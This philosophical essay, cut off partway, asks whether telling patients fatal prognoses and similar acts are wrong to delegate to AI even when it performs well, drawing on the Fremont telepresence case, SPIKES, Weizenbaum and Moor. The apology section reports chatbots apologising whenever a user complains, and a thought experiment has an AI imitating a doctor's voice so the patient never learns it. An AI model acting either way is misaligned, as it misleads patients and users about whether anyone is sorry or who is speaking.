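# Are some tasks wrong to delegate to AI even when it performs them well?

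## What the question asks

To delegate a task is to have another agent do it in one's place. Most disputes about delegating work to artificial intelligence (AI) are about how well the AI does it, but some remain even when nobody doubts the quality. Some people hold that certain acts, such as sentencing a defendant or telling a patient that an illness is fatal, should be done by people even if a machine would do them as well or better. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued for limits of this kind in a 1976 book. Disclosure, or telling a patient a diagnosis or prognosis, is a useful test case because part of it is conveying information, which machines do well, and people disagree about what the rest of it is.

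In March 2019 an ambulance took Ernest Quintana, 78 and dying of chronic lung disease, to the Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California. That night his granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, was alone with him in intensive care when a nurse came in and said a doctor would be making his rounds. A machine then rolled in with a doctor on its screen. CBS News' *Fremont Kaiser Patient Told He's Dying Via Tele-Robot Doctor Visit* (2019) reports that the doctor said the results were back and there was "no lung left". Quintana was hard of hearing in his right ear and the machine could not get to the other side of the bed, so Wilharm had to repeat the words to him. When she asked about hospice care at home, the doctor said he did not know whether Quintana would get home. Quintana died two days after reaching the hospital. His daughter Catherine said that news of this kind "should be done by a human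 being and not a machine".

But a human had done it. The "robot" was a video link on wheels, and no AI took part. Michelle Gaskill-Hames, a senior vice president at Kaiser, told ABC7 News that the call followed earlier in-person conversations and that a nurse was in the room; a Kaiser employee is visible in the background of Wilharm's recording. Taken literally, Catherine Quintana's sentence was false, but it seems to express a real complaint.

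She might have been missing at least three things. The first is someone physically in the room, who could walk round to the patient's good ear or take the patient's hand. Toomey (2019), in *How to Think About Prognosis by Telemedicine*, suggests that the lack of touch may be more than an inconvenience, because human touch has such deep roots. The second is a human author, who finds words for this particular patient. (Catherine Quintana also told ABC7 News that the doctor "was reading a script".) The third is a human who takes responsibility for the words and will answer for them tomorrow. The Fremont doctor was not physically present, may or may not have been speaking in his own words, and was certainly there to take responsibility. If an AI system replaced him on the screen, the human author and the responsible human would be missing too. If a nurse read the AI's words aloud at the bedside,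 someone would be physically present, but there would still be no human author. Someone could object to one of these arrangements without objecting to the others.

### Holding performance equal

Much of what went wrong in Fremont was bad execution. In *Delivering Bad News Via Robot*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman asked whether the fault lay with the technology, with clumsy use of it, or with a doctor who gave bad news badly and would have done so in person. Joel Zivot, an intensive care doctor, described a better call in Slate. At two in the morning, he spoke by video to the family of a dying man 200 miles away. He admitted that the set-up was strange, went through the data without hurry, and looked into the lens so that his eyes would meet theirs. He concluded that the doctor's skill in communicating is what counts. Selinger and Caplan, in *The Problem With Doctors Communicating via Robot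 is Attitudes About Technology*, reply that some people would feel disrespected by a doctor on a screen, even the kindest in the world.

Whether or not that reply is correct, it is the right kind of objection to examine, because it still applies when the AI performs the task without fault. We can isolate such objections by assuming *equal performance*, meaning that the AI does the task at least as well as a competent person by every measure that does not mention who did it. For disclosing a prognosis, those measures would include whether the prognosis is accurate, how much the patient understands and remembers, and how the patient is coping a month later.

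Because of its last clause, the definition of equal performance leaves out reactions that depend on who did the work. Suppose a patient finds a message comforting, then feels cheated on learning that no person wrote it. Equal performance includes the comfort but not the feeling of being cheated. If it included every reaction a patient could have, the assumption would come close to settling the question by definition.

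Objections based on error, bias and unreliability don't apply here, because they are all reasons to think the AI does the job worse, and this question is about tasks it does well. They matter a great deal in practice, and a hospital choosing a system this year should probably focus almost entirely on them. But someone who opposes letting an AI tell patients their prognoses only because it makes mistakes would have no objection to an accurate one.

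Some objections that sound like matters of principle are also about outcomes. People often say that a human must make grave decisions because a human can explain them. The economist Daniel Susskind, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do*, points out that this is an appeal to an outcome, and a weak one. A doctor pressed on how she reached a diagnosis will eventually fall back on judgement and intuition, whereas a machine may one day give reasons that are easier to grasp. He argues more generally that someone who cares only about outcomes has no moral objection left once machines outperform people. The objectors who remain attach moral weight to how the task gets done. Such objectors exist outside philosophy. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises a survey of American adults by Simon Friis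 and James Riley, which found that some resistance to AI fades when people imagine a more capable system and some does not.

The assumption is only that the AI performs the task well. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), a paper about education, makes a similar assumption. Its "perfect AI" executes flawlessly once somebody has set the goals, but has no rightful authority to choose the goals or to settle who must answer for the result. The same restriction belongs here, because whether an AI may decide a person's fate, and who answers if it does, are among the questions in dispute, and assuming that the AI is skilled should not settle them.

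### Wrong, worse, unwelcome, impossible

Calling a delegation *wrong* here means that it breaks a duty or wrongs somebody, so there are grounds for complaint even if everything went smoothly. People upset about a case like Quintana's often mean this, but they often mean one of several other things, and the arguments become confused when nobody separates these meanings.

They may mean that the delegation was *worse*. Krasniansky's *Navigating Sensitive Hospital Conversations in the Age of Telemedicine* compares the Fremont call to poor bedside manner, which can do harm without breaching any duty. A brusque surgeon is worse than a gentle one, and a patient who gets the brusque one has had bad luck. This complaint no longer applies if the AI performs the task as well as a person would.

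Or they may mean that it was *unwelcome*. Many patients would rather hear bad news from the senior consultant than from the junior doctor on duty, though the junior doctor wrongs nobody by delivering it. Klugman adds that a grieving family may be looking for something to blame. So the family's anger does not by itself show that the hospital wronged anyone. But if hospitals have a duty to ask patients how they want to hear such news, then it is wrong to deliver it in an unwelcome way without asking, or after ignoring the answer.

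A further claim is that delegating some tasks is *impossible*. I can't learn to swim by hiring a coach to swim my lengths for me. Some philosophers think that certain acts between people are like this. If disclosure is one of them, then an AI that displays the right sentences has not disclosed anything, even though the patient now has the information. Any wrong would lie in the hospital treating the job as done. "AI can't really do this" and "AI shouldn't do this" therefore need different defences, though the same people tend to make both claims.

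Saying that a task is wrong to delegate need not mean that it is never acceptable to delegate it. Klugman recalls Jerri Nielsen, the doctor at an Antarctic station who found that she had breast cancer during the dark season, when hardly anyone could get in or out. She had to verify and discuss the diagnosis by telemedicine, and it would be odd to accuse the remote doctors of wrongdoing. Even when there is a real reason against delegating, a stronger reason can outweigh it. Assuming that the AI is as good as the person lets us ask whether any reason against delegating remains, and how much it weighs.

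### Deciding, drafting and delivering

"Letting AI tell the patient" could describe several different arrangements. A hospital might let AI determine the prognosis and decide whether, when and how fully to disclose it. It might let AI draft the words, or deliver them to the patient.

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) drew a closely related distinction in *Forms of Talk*. He argued that people conflate three roles when they talk about "the speaker": the animator, who produces the sounds; the author, who selects the sentiments and the wording; and the principal, who is "committed to what the words say". One person usually fills all three roles, but someone who reads out a deposition is only the animator.

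In Fremont the doctor was animator and principal, and also author unless Catherine Quintana was right about the script. He kept these roles over the video link, since Goffman allows an animator to speak through a loudspeaker or a telephone. Wilharm became a second animator when she repeated the prognosis into her grandfather's good ear. The ethicist Alex John London, quoted by Cook in *Bedside manner 101*, thought a patient's loved one should not be asked to do this. Her grandfather did have a human voice at his bedside, which is awkward for anybody who thinks that is enough.

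In the reverse case, a doctor sits on the edge of the bed, holds the patient's hand, and recites word for word a text that an AI wrote. An AI also worked out the prognosis, and the doctor has not checked it. The patient has the physical presence that was missing in Fremont. Someone who finds this more disturbing than the video call cares more about authorship or judgement than about presence.

The case also shows where Goffman's scheme differs from the division into deciding, drafting and delivering. The doctor on the bed is the principal because he commits himself to what he says, yet he has decided nothing. Calling him the principal obscures the serious question of whether a human who puts his name to a machine's decision can really answer for it.

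### What telling a patient involves

Doctors learn disclosure as a procedure. The version that many of them learn comes from Baile, Buckman and colleagues (2000), in *SPIKES*, a paper by clinicians at cancer centres in Houston and Toronto, and the name is an acronym for its steps:

1. *Setting up.* Find somewhere private, ask whom the patient wants there, sit down, make eye contact, silence the pager.
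2. *Perception.* Ask what the patient already understands ("before you tell, ask").
3. *Invitation.* Find out how much the patient wants to know. Some want very little.
4. *Knowledge.* Warn that bad news is coming, then give the facts in plain words and small pieces, checking that the patient follows.
5. *Emotions.* Watch for the reaction, identify it and its cause, and say something that connects the two.
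6. *Strategy and summary.* If the patient is ready, work out a plan together.

The Fremont visit failed this standard at the first step. The patient could not hear, and Wilharm, who had expected a routine call, was astonished by the news.

Information is most obviously transferred in the knowledge step, when the doctor gives the patient medical facts. Baile and colleagues call this "the one-way part" of the dialogue. In the perception step, the patient gives information to the doctor. The strategy step also involves some information, because the patient needs to hear the options. If disclosure were only an exchange of information, it would be hard to see what a sufficiently good machine could leave out.

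The other parts are less clear. Invitation looks like more fact-finding, but a patient who says "not today" also changes what the doctor may properly say next. Strategy involves sharing responsibility for a choice, and it usually ends with somebody committing to do things, such as keeping the pain under control. Baile and colleagues explain that sitting down relaxes the patient and is also a sign that the doctor will not rush. An AI might relax the patient just as well. But the sign is meaningful because the doctor has other things to do, while an AI system can stay without giving up any of its other conversations.

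The clearest example is in the emotions step, where Baile and colleagues recommend replies including "I can see how upsetting this is to you" and "I was also hoping for a better result". The first is about the patient, and anything that reads distress accurately could get it right. The second is true only if the speaker was hoping for a better result. An AI could produce both sentences at the right moment, but if it was not hoping for anything, the second would be false even if the patient took it well.

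None of this shows that a person has to do these things. When Baile and colleagues polled doctors at a 1998 cancer symposium, 52% expected to find the emotions step hardest, against 7% for the knowledge step, and nearly half rated their own ability to break bad news as fair or worse. That could equally be an argument for using a machine, since a better performer would help most with the steps that people do badly. Baile and colleagues mostly defend their advice by its results, such as better understanding and less isolation, and they concede that they did not derive the protocol entirely from data. The results they report from their own workshops concern doctors' confidence. In *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, McCollom and Tsang (2026) call the human connection that the protocol fosters "irreplaceable", but they don't argue for this claim.

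### Four answers

Toomey writes that we need a theory of what matters in telling people that they are dying before we ask whether technology can preserve it. He allows that only the information may matter, or that even a show of compassion may not be enough. Four positions offer such a theory or a way to do without one.

The *performance view* is that delegating a task to an AI is not wrong if the AI does it well enough, judged by all the effects, including how people feel about an AI doing it.

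The *personal-act view* is that some acts have *personal value*, which is value they have because a person did them, beyond their other results. On this view, these acts lose their point or become different acts if no person does them.

According to the *answerability view*, people subject to certain acts have a claim to a human who decides for reasons and whom they can hold to account.

The *choice view* holds that the person affected should decide whether a human or an AI performs the act. Selinger and Caplan hold this view about video calls, and think hospitals should ask for consent on admission.

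## The view that good performance settles the matter

Hospitals tell patients their diagnoses for the patients' sake, and most of the case for the performance view follows from this. If a patient would be just as well informed, calm and ready to plan after hearing the diagnosis from an AI system, it is hard to see who would lose anything.

In the performance view, "as well" covers people's reactions to who did the work, which the definition of equal performance left out. If a patient feels cheated, that is a bad effect of delegating, even if readers who don't know the source often rate AI's wording highly. The view therefore allows hospitals to delegate a task when the effects of doing so on everyone are good enough overall, which a machine's skill alone doesn't guarantee.

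The next premise is that refusing to delegate deprives someone of help. A doctor who spends forty minutes with one family can't give that time to another. The podcast 99% Invisible describes an early version of this argument. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist's side of a conversation. His friend Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist, had worked at a big state hospital where patients were lucky to get one session of therapy a month, and he began to promote ELIZA as a possible treatment. On most days, the alternative to a program for those patients was no therapist at all.

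Human doctors also vary in how well they break bad news. The poll by Baile and colleagues suggested that many doubt their skill at it, and even a good doctor may do it badly at the end of a night shift. To say that an AI performs as well as a doctor is to compare it with a competent one, but patients get whichever doctor is on duty.

The last premise is the moral claim that anyone who makes people worse off needs a reason, and that the reason must identify something somebody gains. "It should be a person" does not yet identify a gain. Opponents can attack the premise about scarcity, since a hospital could hire more doctors, but a defender will ask what else that money could have bought. A more serious objection rejects the starting premise that tasks like disclosure matter only for their results.

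### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Computer scientists had almost exactly this argument in 1976. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum opposed giving certain tasks to computers, regardless of how well they could do them. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him as saying that only humans ought to attempt some acts of thought, "however intelligent machines may be made to be".

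John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) reports that McCarthy could see no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. The two men agreed that neither a human nor a computer should do a task that ought not to be done at all, and that psychotherapy was sometimes worth doing, so the only remaining question was who or what should do it.

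Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but asked what it does to the patient and the surgeon. He thought that surgeons who spend years seeing patients as objects to cut and sew often come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He accepted that surgeons need some distance while operating, but thought nobody should ever push or even encourage patients to regard themselves as mere objects. He feared that therapy by computer "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image", and wrote that this was basically his objection. He also believed that machine therapy would change people's idea of what a human being is, and that the change would be "prohibitively costly to human culture".

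An objection about price and cost is an objection about effects. McCarthy could have accepted it and replied that a treatment which leaves people thinking of themselves as objects hasn't cured them. (Weizenbaum nearly says so himself, since he could not see how such a system could "cure" anyone in a sufficiently broad sense of the word.) The two would then disagree only about what happens to patients, which could be tested by giving some patients the program and others a therapist, then asking them a year later how they see themselves. Weizenbaum offered no such evidence in his reply, only the word "necessarily". The harm to culture would also be an effect, though it would be harder to measure because it would come from millions of conversations rather than one.

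Weizenbaum also held that treating someone as less than a "whole person" dehumanises them, which he called "simply a statement of fact". On this view, a patient could be dehumanised without noticing it, and even while recovering well. Defenders of the performance view can count damage to patients' self-image as a failure of performance, but they can't accommodate this claim in the same way. However, Weizenbaum gave it less support than his other claims.

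Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, tried to set the book's reasoning out in steps, with some misgivings about compressing 280 pages into a few lines. In simpler words, they run:

1. It is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, or to cause others to do so.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever part of human experience no language can describe.
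3. So it is wrong to give computers work that calls for understanding human problems and feeling empathy for them.

Buchanan, also a computer scientist at Stanford, doubted that anyone could apply the first step as it stands. Elections work better when the system treats voters as anonymous. Similarly, a pathologist who examines a biopsy may never meet the patient, and nobody thinks that she wrongs him. The principle must apply to only some tasks, and the disagreement is about which ones. Buchanan also pointed out that, taken to an extreme, this outlook would rank the worst human decision maker above the best possible program.

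Weizenbaum's refusal to argue seems to have bothered Buchanan most. Weizenbaum had asked why anyone should have to state the reason for stopping research he considered dangerous. Buchanan thought there was "just as much madness" in assuming that such decisions need no justification as in treating people as objects. He added that we don't know what another person's conscience tells him, so knowing that he has consulted it doesn't necessarily make us feel safer.

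The geneticist Joshua Lederberg found one argument in the book more persuasive than the rest. He wrote that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human, "in a word, of having shared love" (Lederberg, 1976). This may well be true, but it is an argument about competence. It implies that a machine without that experience will understand people less well and so do the work worse, which means it doesn't apply when the machine performs as well as a person. Someone could insist that the experience matters even when it makes no difference to the work, but that would be a version of the personal-act view and would need its own defence.

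### Moor's instrumental test

Three years later, the philosopher James Moor gave a more careful version of McCarthy's position in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He argued that we need evidence to judge how well a computer makes decisions, and that the evidence needed depends on the kind of decision. Some decisions have clear standards. A horse wins or it doesn't, so we can judge a tipster by his record alone, even if he can't explain his choices. Other decisions, such as a professor's grading of essays, have fuzzy standards, so we have to look at the reasons as well. Moor's example of a program that could give reasons for its conclusions was MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

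An AI that tells patients their prognosis has to make two kinds of judgment. A hospital can check whether its prognoses were accurate over a few hundred patients. Whether it was right to tell a frightened man the whole truth on the first evening is less clear-cut, and the hospital would have to read the AI's reasons to judge that.

Weizenbaum had conceded that computers might reach "correct" decisions in court or in psychiatry, but always on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". Moor replied that if "bases" meant the machine's inner workings, we seldom know those of human experts either, and we trust them on their performance. If it meant the justifications the machine gives, people can read them, and they might turn out to be excellent. Weizenbaum had also argued that computers are outsiders to human affairs. Moor answered that an informed outsider can be competent, and that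 a computer that never has a bacterial infection may still make very good decisions about infections. This answer is more convincing for infections, where nobody thinks that having had one makes a better doctor, than it is for grief.

Moor went on to test three rules that might seem to protect people:

- *Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make.* But if a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives, there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide.
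- *Computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently.* But some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence.
- *Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override.* But if computers drove cars far more safely, and accidents soared whenever people took over, it would be better to stop people taking over.

His treatment of the second rule goes further than the performance view requires. It would make doctors' dread of these conversations a reason to delegate them, perhaps even to an AI that handled them slightly worse.

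Moor accepted one absolute limit: computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or how we rank them, because we would have no further goals by which to judge the result. He thought this ruled out very little. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can keep to the limit, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. For example, an AI that chooses how bluntly to state a prognosis is trading the patient's peace of mind against the patient's chance to plan, even if nobody wrote those priorities down. A defender of the performance view could ask people to set the priorities first and check the results afterwards, but people would then keep more of the work than Moor seems to have expected.

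### Costs that arrive later

Delegating a task to AI can affect people who have nothing to do with that task. Doctors who leave work to AI may get worse at it, and a later patient may need them to do it without AI. One measurement of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher share means fewer cancers and deaths afterwards.

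Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths on the screen. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

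That is a large fall for three months, and AI may not explain all of it. The researchers did not assign anyone at random, so the season, a different mix of patients or an existing trend could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for similar reasons in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill. AI may even improve beginners' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study evaluated only six doctors.

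If the Polish result is entirely due to AI, defenders of the performance view can count it as a harm of using AI. Suppose detection is five points above the old level when doctors use AI (an invented figure) and six points below it when they work without AI. The hospital then finds adenomas in more patients than it did before AI only if it uses AI in more than about 55% of its examinations. If it uses AI for half of its patients, it finds adenomas in slightly fewer. Randomised trials suggested that AI would raise detection, but studies of everyday practice have since cast doubt on this, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial.

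The calculation works only for the policy as a whole. No single examination with AI noticeably weakens a doctor's ability to spot problems, so someone who judged each examination separately would approve them all and miss the cumulative loss. The same holds for the harm to culture that Weizenbaum describes. Defenders of the performance view therefore have to judge practices as well as single acts.

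Doctors may lose the skill of breaking bad news at a different rate from the skill of spotting adenomas. They might also lose something other than skill. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that caring is a set of abilities which people keep only by practising them. One is the ability to turn a vague sense that something matters into words they can share and stand by. Rousse thinks that people who let AI draft their messages cut that process short. A doctor who must find her own words for a dying man has to work out what she thinks about him, which she can skip if she reads out an AI's draft.

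Rousse gives a philosophical argument and no measurements, so nobody knows how large this harm is. The performance view can still count it as an effect. Although the view can include any harm that someone proposes, it isn't empty, because a harm counts only if it makes a difference to somebody, and a larger benefit can outweigh it. A more practical worry is that a hospital can count days of waiting but not the erosion of care, so the waiting will probably carry more weight in a real decision.

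### Putting a weight on the person

Jeremy Bentham proposed in the eighteenth century that we judge an act by adding up its pleasures and pains. He listed seven things to consider about each: how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is, how near it is, whether it leads to more of the same, whether it leads to its opposite, and how many people it affects. News of approaching death scores badly for the patient on most of these, but the number of people affected can change the result, because relatives who know that a death is coming can prepare for it.

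That sum is about whether to tell the patient at all. If an AI delivers the news instead of the doctor, most of the entries stay the same, since the news is just as bad. The main changes are in how long the patient waits, how clear the explanation is, how much distress the doctor avoids, and any value in hearing the news from a person. Someone who holds the performance view can grant, for the sake of argument, that this last item is real personal value and give it a weight.

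Here is an invented case with invented numbers. A scan on Monday shows that a woman's cancer is beyond treatment. An AI system can tell her that evening, or her consultant can tell her when he next has a free hour. Measure everything in days of waiting, and suppose that the AI's clearer explanation is worth two days and that hearing the news from a person is worth six. Delegating then does more good when

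*wd* + *c* > *v*

where *d* is the number of days saved, *w* is the cost of each day, *c* is the value of the clearer explanation and *v* is the personal value. With *w* at 1, the balance tips at four days. If the consultant is free on Wednesday, she should wait for him. If he is away until the following Monday, the AI should tell her tonight.

The tipping point drops to three days if the consultant's hour would spare another patient a day's wait. It rises to five if each delegated conversation also weakens his skill and so harms later patients by the equivalent of two days.

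The harm done by each day of waiting matters more than either of these. If we set those two adjustments aside and suppose that the woman has only weeks to live, so that each day of not knowing harms her three times as much, waiting for a person is worthwhile only up to one and a third days, and even Wednesday is too late. By this arithmetic, the machine becomes the better choice soonest for patients who are close to death, the patients many people would least like to leave to a machine. They could reply that a human voice is also worth more to the dying. If *v* also triples, to 18, the limit rises to more than five days. So the answer depends on whether the harm of waiting or the value of a person rises faster as death approaches, which the formula can't determine.

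Whether to delegate also depends on who else is available. If a junior doctor is free on Monday evening and would explain the result as well as the consultant, the AI saves no time, and its explanation alone would have to be worth more than six days. Much of the case for delegating in this example comes from the shortage of doctors.

The numbers are made up, but a hospital that makes a patient wait two days for a doctor but would not make her wait a month is already acting as if the doctor's presence were worth a wait of between two days and a month.

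### Reasons that are not weights

In a variant of the case, the consultant can see the woman tonight, but only by keeping 200 other patients waiting an hour longer. Those hours add up to more than eight days, which exceeds the personal value of six, so under the formula the hospital should use the AI, even before counting the clearer explanation. Yet none of the 200 would lose more than an hour. Many people will feel that this is the wrong way to decide, and a higher value for *v* won't satisfy them, because even if it were 60, an hour's delay for 2,000 patients would outweigh it. They object that if the woman has a claim to hear this from a person, small conveniences to others should not be weighed against it, however many people receive them.

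Elections give a similar example. If a forecaster always knew how every resident of a town would vote, the council could cancel the election and install the candidate who would have won. The town would get the same mayor for less money, and nobody would have to spend time voting. Most residents would still say that the council had taken something from them, and that the time saved didn't make up for it.

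The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* makes a claim of this type about machines. It argues that the problem with computers' decisions is that they are "of a fundamentally different nature", not that they are morally worse. The essay contrasts harm by a moral agent, where the victim can complain of injustice or of a violated right, with harm by something that isn't a moral agent. If this is correct, better performance doesn't solve the problem. Weizenbaum also seems to have had this type of reason in mind. In a passage that Moor quotes, he called it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that we cannot tell a computer.

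A duty can yield to an emergency without yielding to any number of small benefits. A father who has promised to collect his daughter from school may break the promise to save a life, but not to spare 500 strangers a minute each in a queue. This weakens a reply that defenders of the performance view may make, that nearly everyone drops their objection to delegating when the stakes are high enough, so some amount of benefit must always outweigh it. They may cite the doctor stranded in Antarctica, whom hardly anybody would have told to go without remote help, but that case was an emergency.

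A better reply is that hospitals already have to weigh minor benefits against serious needs. When a clinic gives each patient twenty minutes instead of an hour, patients receiving terrible news get less time so that many others wait a little less. People may think twenty minutes is too short, but few think the clinic was wrong to weigh one against the other. Anyone who says having a person deliver the news should be exempt from such weighing has to explain how that differs from the forty minutes these patients already give up.

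Defenders can also support firm rules for their effects. Moor warned that economic incentives could discourage people from asking how competent a computer is and why using it is better. A hospital that saves money by delegating will be tempted to set *v* low, so a flat rule that a person must deliver every fatal prognosis might do more good than weighing each case. But this would justify the rule only while the temptation lasted. If the hospital broke the rule, the patient could complain only that it had ignored a useful policy, whereas most people who want such a rule think the hospital would have wronged the patient.

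## The view that some acts need a person to do them

Anyone who thinks the hospital would have wronged the patient has to explain what it owed her. On the personal-act view, the hospital owed her an act only a person can do. An AI system could give her the same words, but on this view it would be performing a different act.

The same behaviour often amounts to different acts. Herzog (2025), in *AI, proofing, and the meaning of what we do*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man moves his arm to pump water, pumps the water to poison the people in a house, and poisons them to overthrow a regime. Herzog asks which parts of this the man could delegate to people who don't know about the rest. A hired hand could do the pumping, but if he knew nothing of the plot, he would not be trying to overthrow anybody. Similarly, a friend might say "I'm so sorry" to offer condolences,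 and a stagehand might say it to test a microphone.

The argument for the view has four steps:

1. Some acts express an attitude, such as remorse or gratitude, or commit whoever does them to something.
2. These acts have their particular value only if the one who does them holds the attitude or can keep the commitment.
3. Current AI systems don't hold such attitudes and can't keep such commitments.
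4. So an AI system that takes over one of these tasks does a different act, which lacks that value.

This shows at most that the delegated act is a lesser one. To show that delegating is wrong, the argument must also show either that the recipient was owed the full act or that someone presented the lesser act as the full one.

The third step is weaker for commitments than for attitudes. *AI Declaration* argues that AI systems already perform declarations (speech acts that change social facts) when institutions give them that role. If a hospital's booking system confirms a bed for Thursday, the hospital has committed itself just as if a clerk had confirmed it. The step is stronger for commitments that nobody else can keep on one's behalf, such as resolving to be more careful.

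### An apology from a chatbot

Apologies involve both an attitude and a commitment of that personal kind. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) begins with twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith finds in the weightiest apologies. For example, the person apologising gets the facts right, accepts blame that is theirs, feels something like guilt or sorrow, and commits to not doing it again. At the other extreme is a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold, which could be replaced with music without losing anything.

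Chatbots are wordier. In one of the paper's examples, a user told Microsoft Copilot that a recent wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry to hear that, that it understood how frustrating this can be, and that the user's trust was important to it. In the same reply, it asked what the topic had been.

Smith meant his list as an ideal, so this could still be an apology even though it falls short. Magnus and colleagues therefore also argue that apologising is an act done by speaking, like an umpire's call, and that it requires an attitude towards oneself, roughly that *I* did this. A chatbot writes "I" because people wrote "I" in the texts it learned from. Some philosophers think that language models have something like beliefs, but a system could have beliefs about the world without having any about itself.

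Their other argument is based on the purpose of apologies. A victim who accepts an apology assumes that the offender has had a change of heart and will act on it. Chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified, and people would soon stop valuing apologies from a person who did that. Magnus and colleagues also mention that many chatbots forget one conversation before the next, but this point is becoming outdated because better versions do draw on earlier conversations. They accept that a future system might credibly signal that it will avoid repeating an error, which would provide some of what a commitment does, though still without remorse.

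Users can treat a chatbot's output as if someone were asserting it, then check whether it is true. This pretence works because it directs them to something real, just as people who know there is no hunter in the sky still use Orion's belt to find other stars. But pretending that a chatbot has apologised leads only to further pretences about the chatbot. Similarly, when a patient is given bad news, "The cancer has spread to your liver" is useful whether or not anybody is asserting it, but "I'm so sorry" is much less useful if nobody is sorry.

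Users' preferences among these apologies seem to fit this contrast, at least roughly. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and asked which apology in each pair they preferred. They generally preferred apologies that explained the error, though they showed no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference. When it had suggested nursing or teaching to a young woman who liked problem solving, they favoured an apology that acknowledged the emotional impact. Because participants always chose between two apologies, the experiment can't show whether they wanted an apology at all, or whether those who preferred the sympathetic one thought the sympathy was real.

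### Whether a machine could empathise

A doctor who discloses a prognosis usually has nothing to apologise for, so an argument about medicine has to be broader. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, claim that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They don't object to AI that helps with diagnosis. They define a clinician's empathy as imagining, guided by one's own emotions, what a particular moment is like for this patient. They distinguish recognising what someone feels from sharing the feeling and from being moved to help. They think AI may become very good at recognising feelings, but psychopaths are very good at that too.

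They also argue that empathy improves medical results. Patients often hint at a worry, for instance by saying anxiously that a headache kept coming back, and tell the rest only once they sense the doctor has noticed. Patients fail to follow about half of medical recommendations, but they follow more when they trust a doctor who seems genuinely worried. Cancer patients who sense empathy when they hear their diagnosis cope better afterwards.

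All these findings concern what the patient perceives. Montemayor and colleagues themselves write that the benefits require the patient to feel empathised with. An AI that could produce that feeling would produce the benefits too, and if it couldn't, that would already be a reason not to delegate under the performance view. So the findings don't show that empathy from a person has any value beyond its effects.

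Montemayor and colleagues then imagine someone who grants that the machine's version isn't genuine, calls it "empathy*", and says that it is close enough. They answer that caring for someone takes attention guided by an intention to help, and that a system with no such intention can help only by accident. This seems wrong about reliability, since a smoke alarm doesn't intend to save anybody but doesn't save people by accident either. The answer is better as a point about what patients want, because a patient who wants somebody to pay attention to her doesn't get that from a reliable substitute. To test whether such attention matters in itself, we need a case in which everything else is the same.

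### Two telephone calls

Two women in a hospital each learn by phone that their cancer has spread and that no treatment will stop it. They hear the same voice say the same words with the same pauses, including the sentence "I was also hoping for a better result". The first call comes from a doctor, who means what he says. The second comes from an AI system that imitates his voice. A month later the two women are coping equally well, and neither ever learns which call she had. Did the second woman lose anything?

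A defender of the performance view will say that she didn't, because nothing in her life went worse. But most people believe that something can matter to them even if they never discover it. Suppose a father thinks his daughter rings him every Sunday, but for ten years the caller has been an actor whom she pays. He dies happy without finding out. He lacked something that he thought he had, and he would have said so if he had known.

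The second woman also falsely believes that the caller had been hoping for her. She has lost much less than the father, since the regret of a doctor who has met her twice is worth less than a daughter's love. After the machine's call, she may also be the only person who knows what she has just heard, whereas the doctor who called the first woman knows the news too.

A third woman might hear the same words from a doctor who is thinking about his dinner. If the value lies in the caller's attitude, she has lost much the same thing as the second woman. Defenders of the personal-act view have to accept this, so they can't claim that having a human make the call is enough.

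The story also contains a deception, and people may be reacting to that. Suppose the hospital had told the first two women that a coin toss would decide whether a doctor or a machine rang, and that they would never find out which, and both had agreed. The second woman would then have no false belief, only a hope that somebody was sorry for her when nobody was. I think she would still have missed something, as the loser of a fair draw does, but it would be hard to say that anyone had wronged her.

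### From lesser to wrong

Of the two further premises, deception is easier to defend. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* points out that an AI's claim to share someone's feeling is untruthful, however well the AI words it. Montemayor and colleagues call simulated empathy manipulative because it triggers reactions that belong to contact with another living creature.

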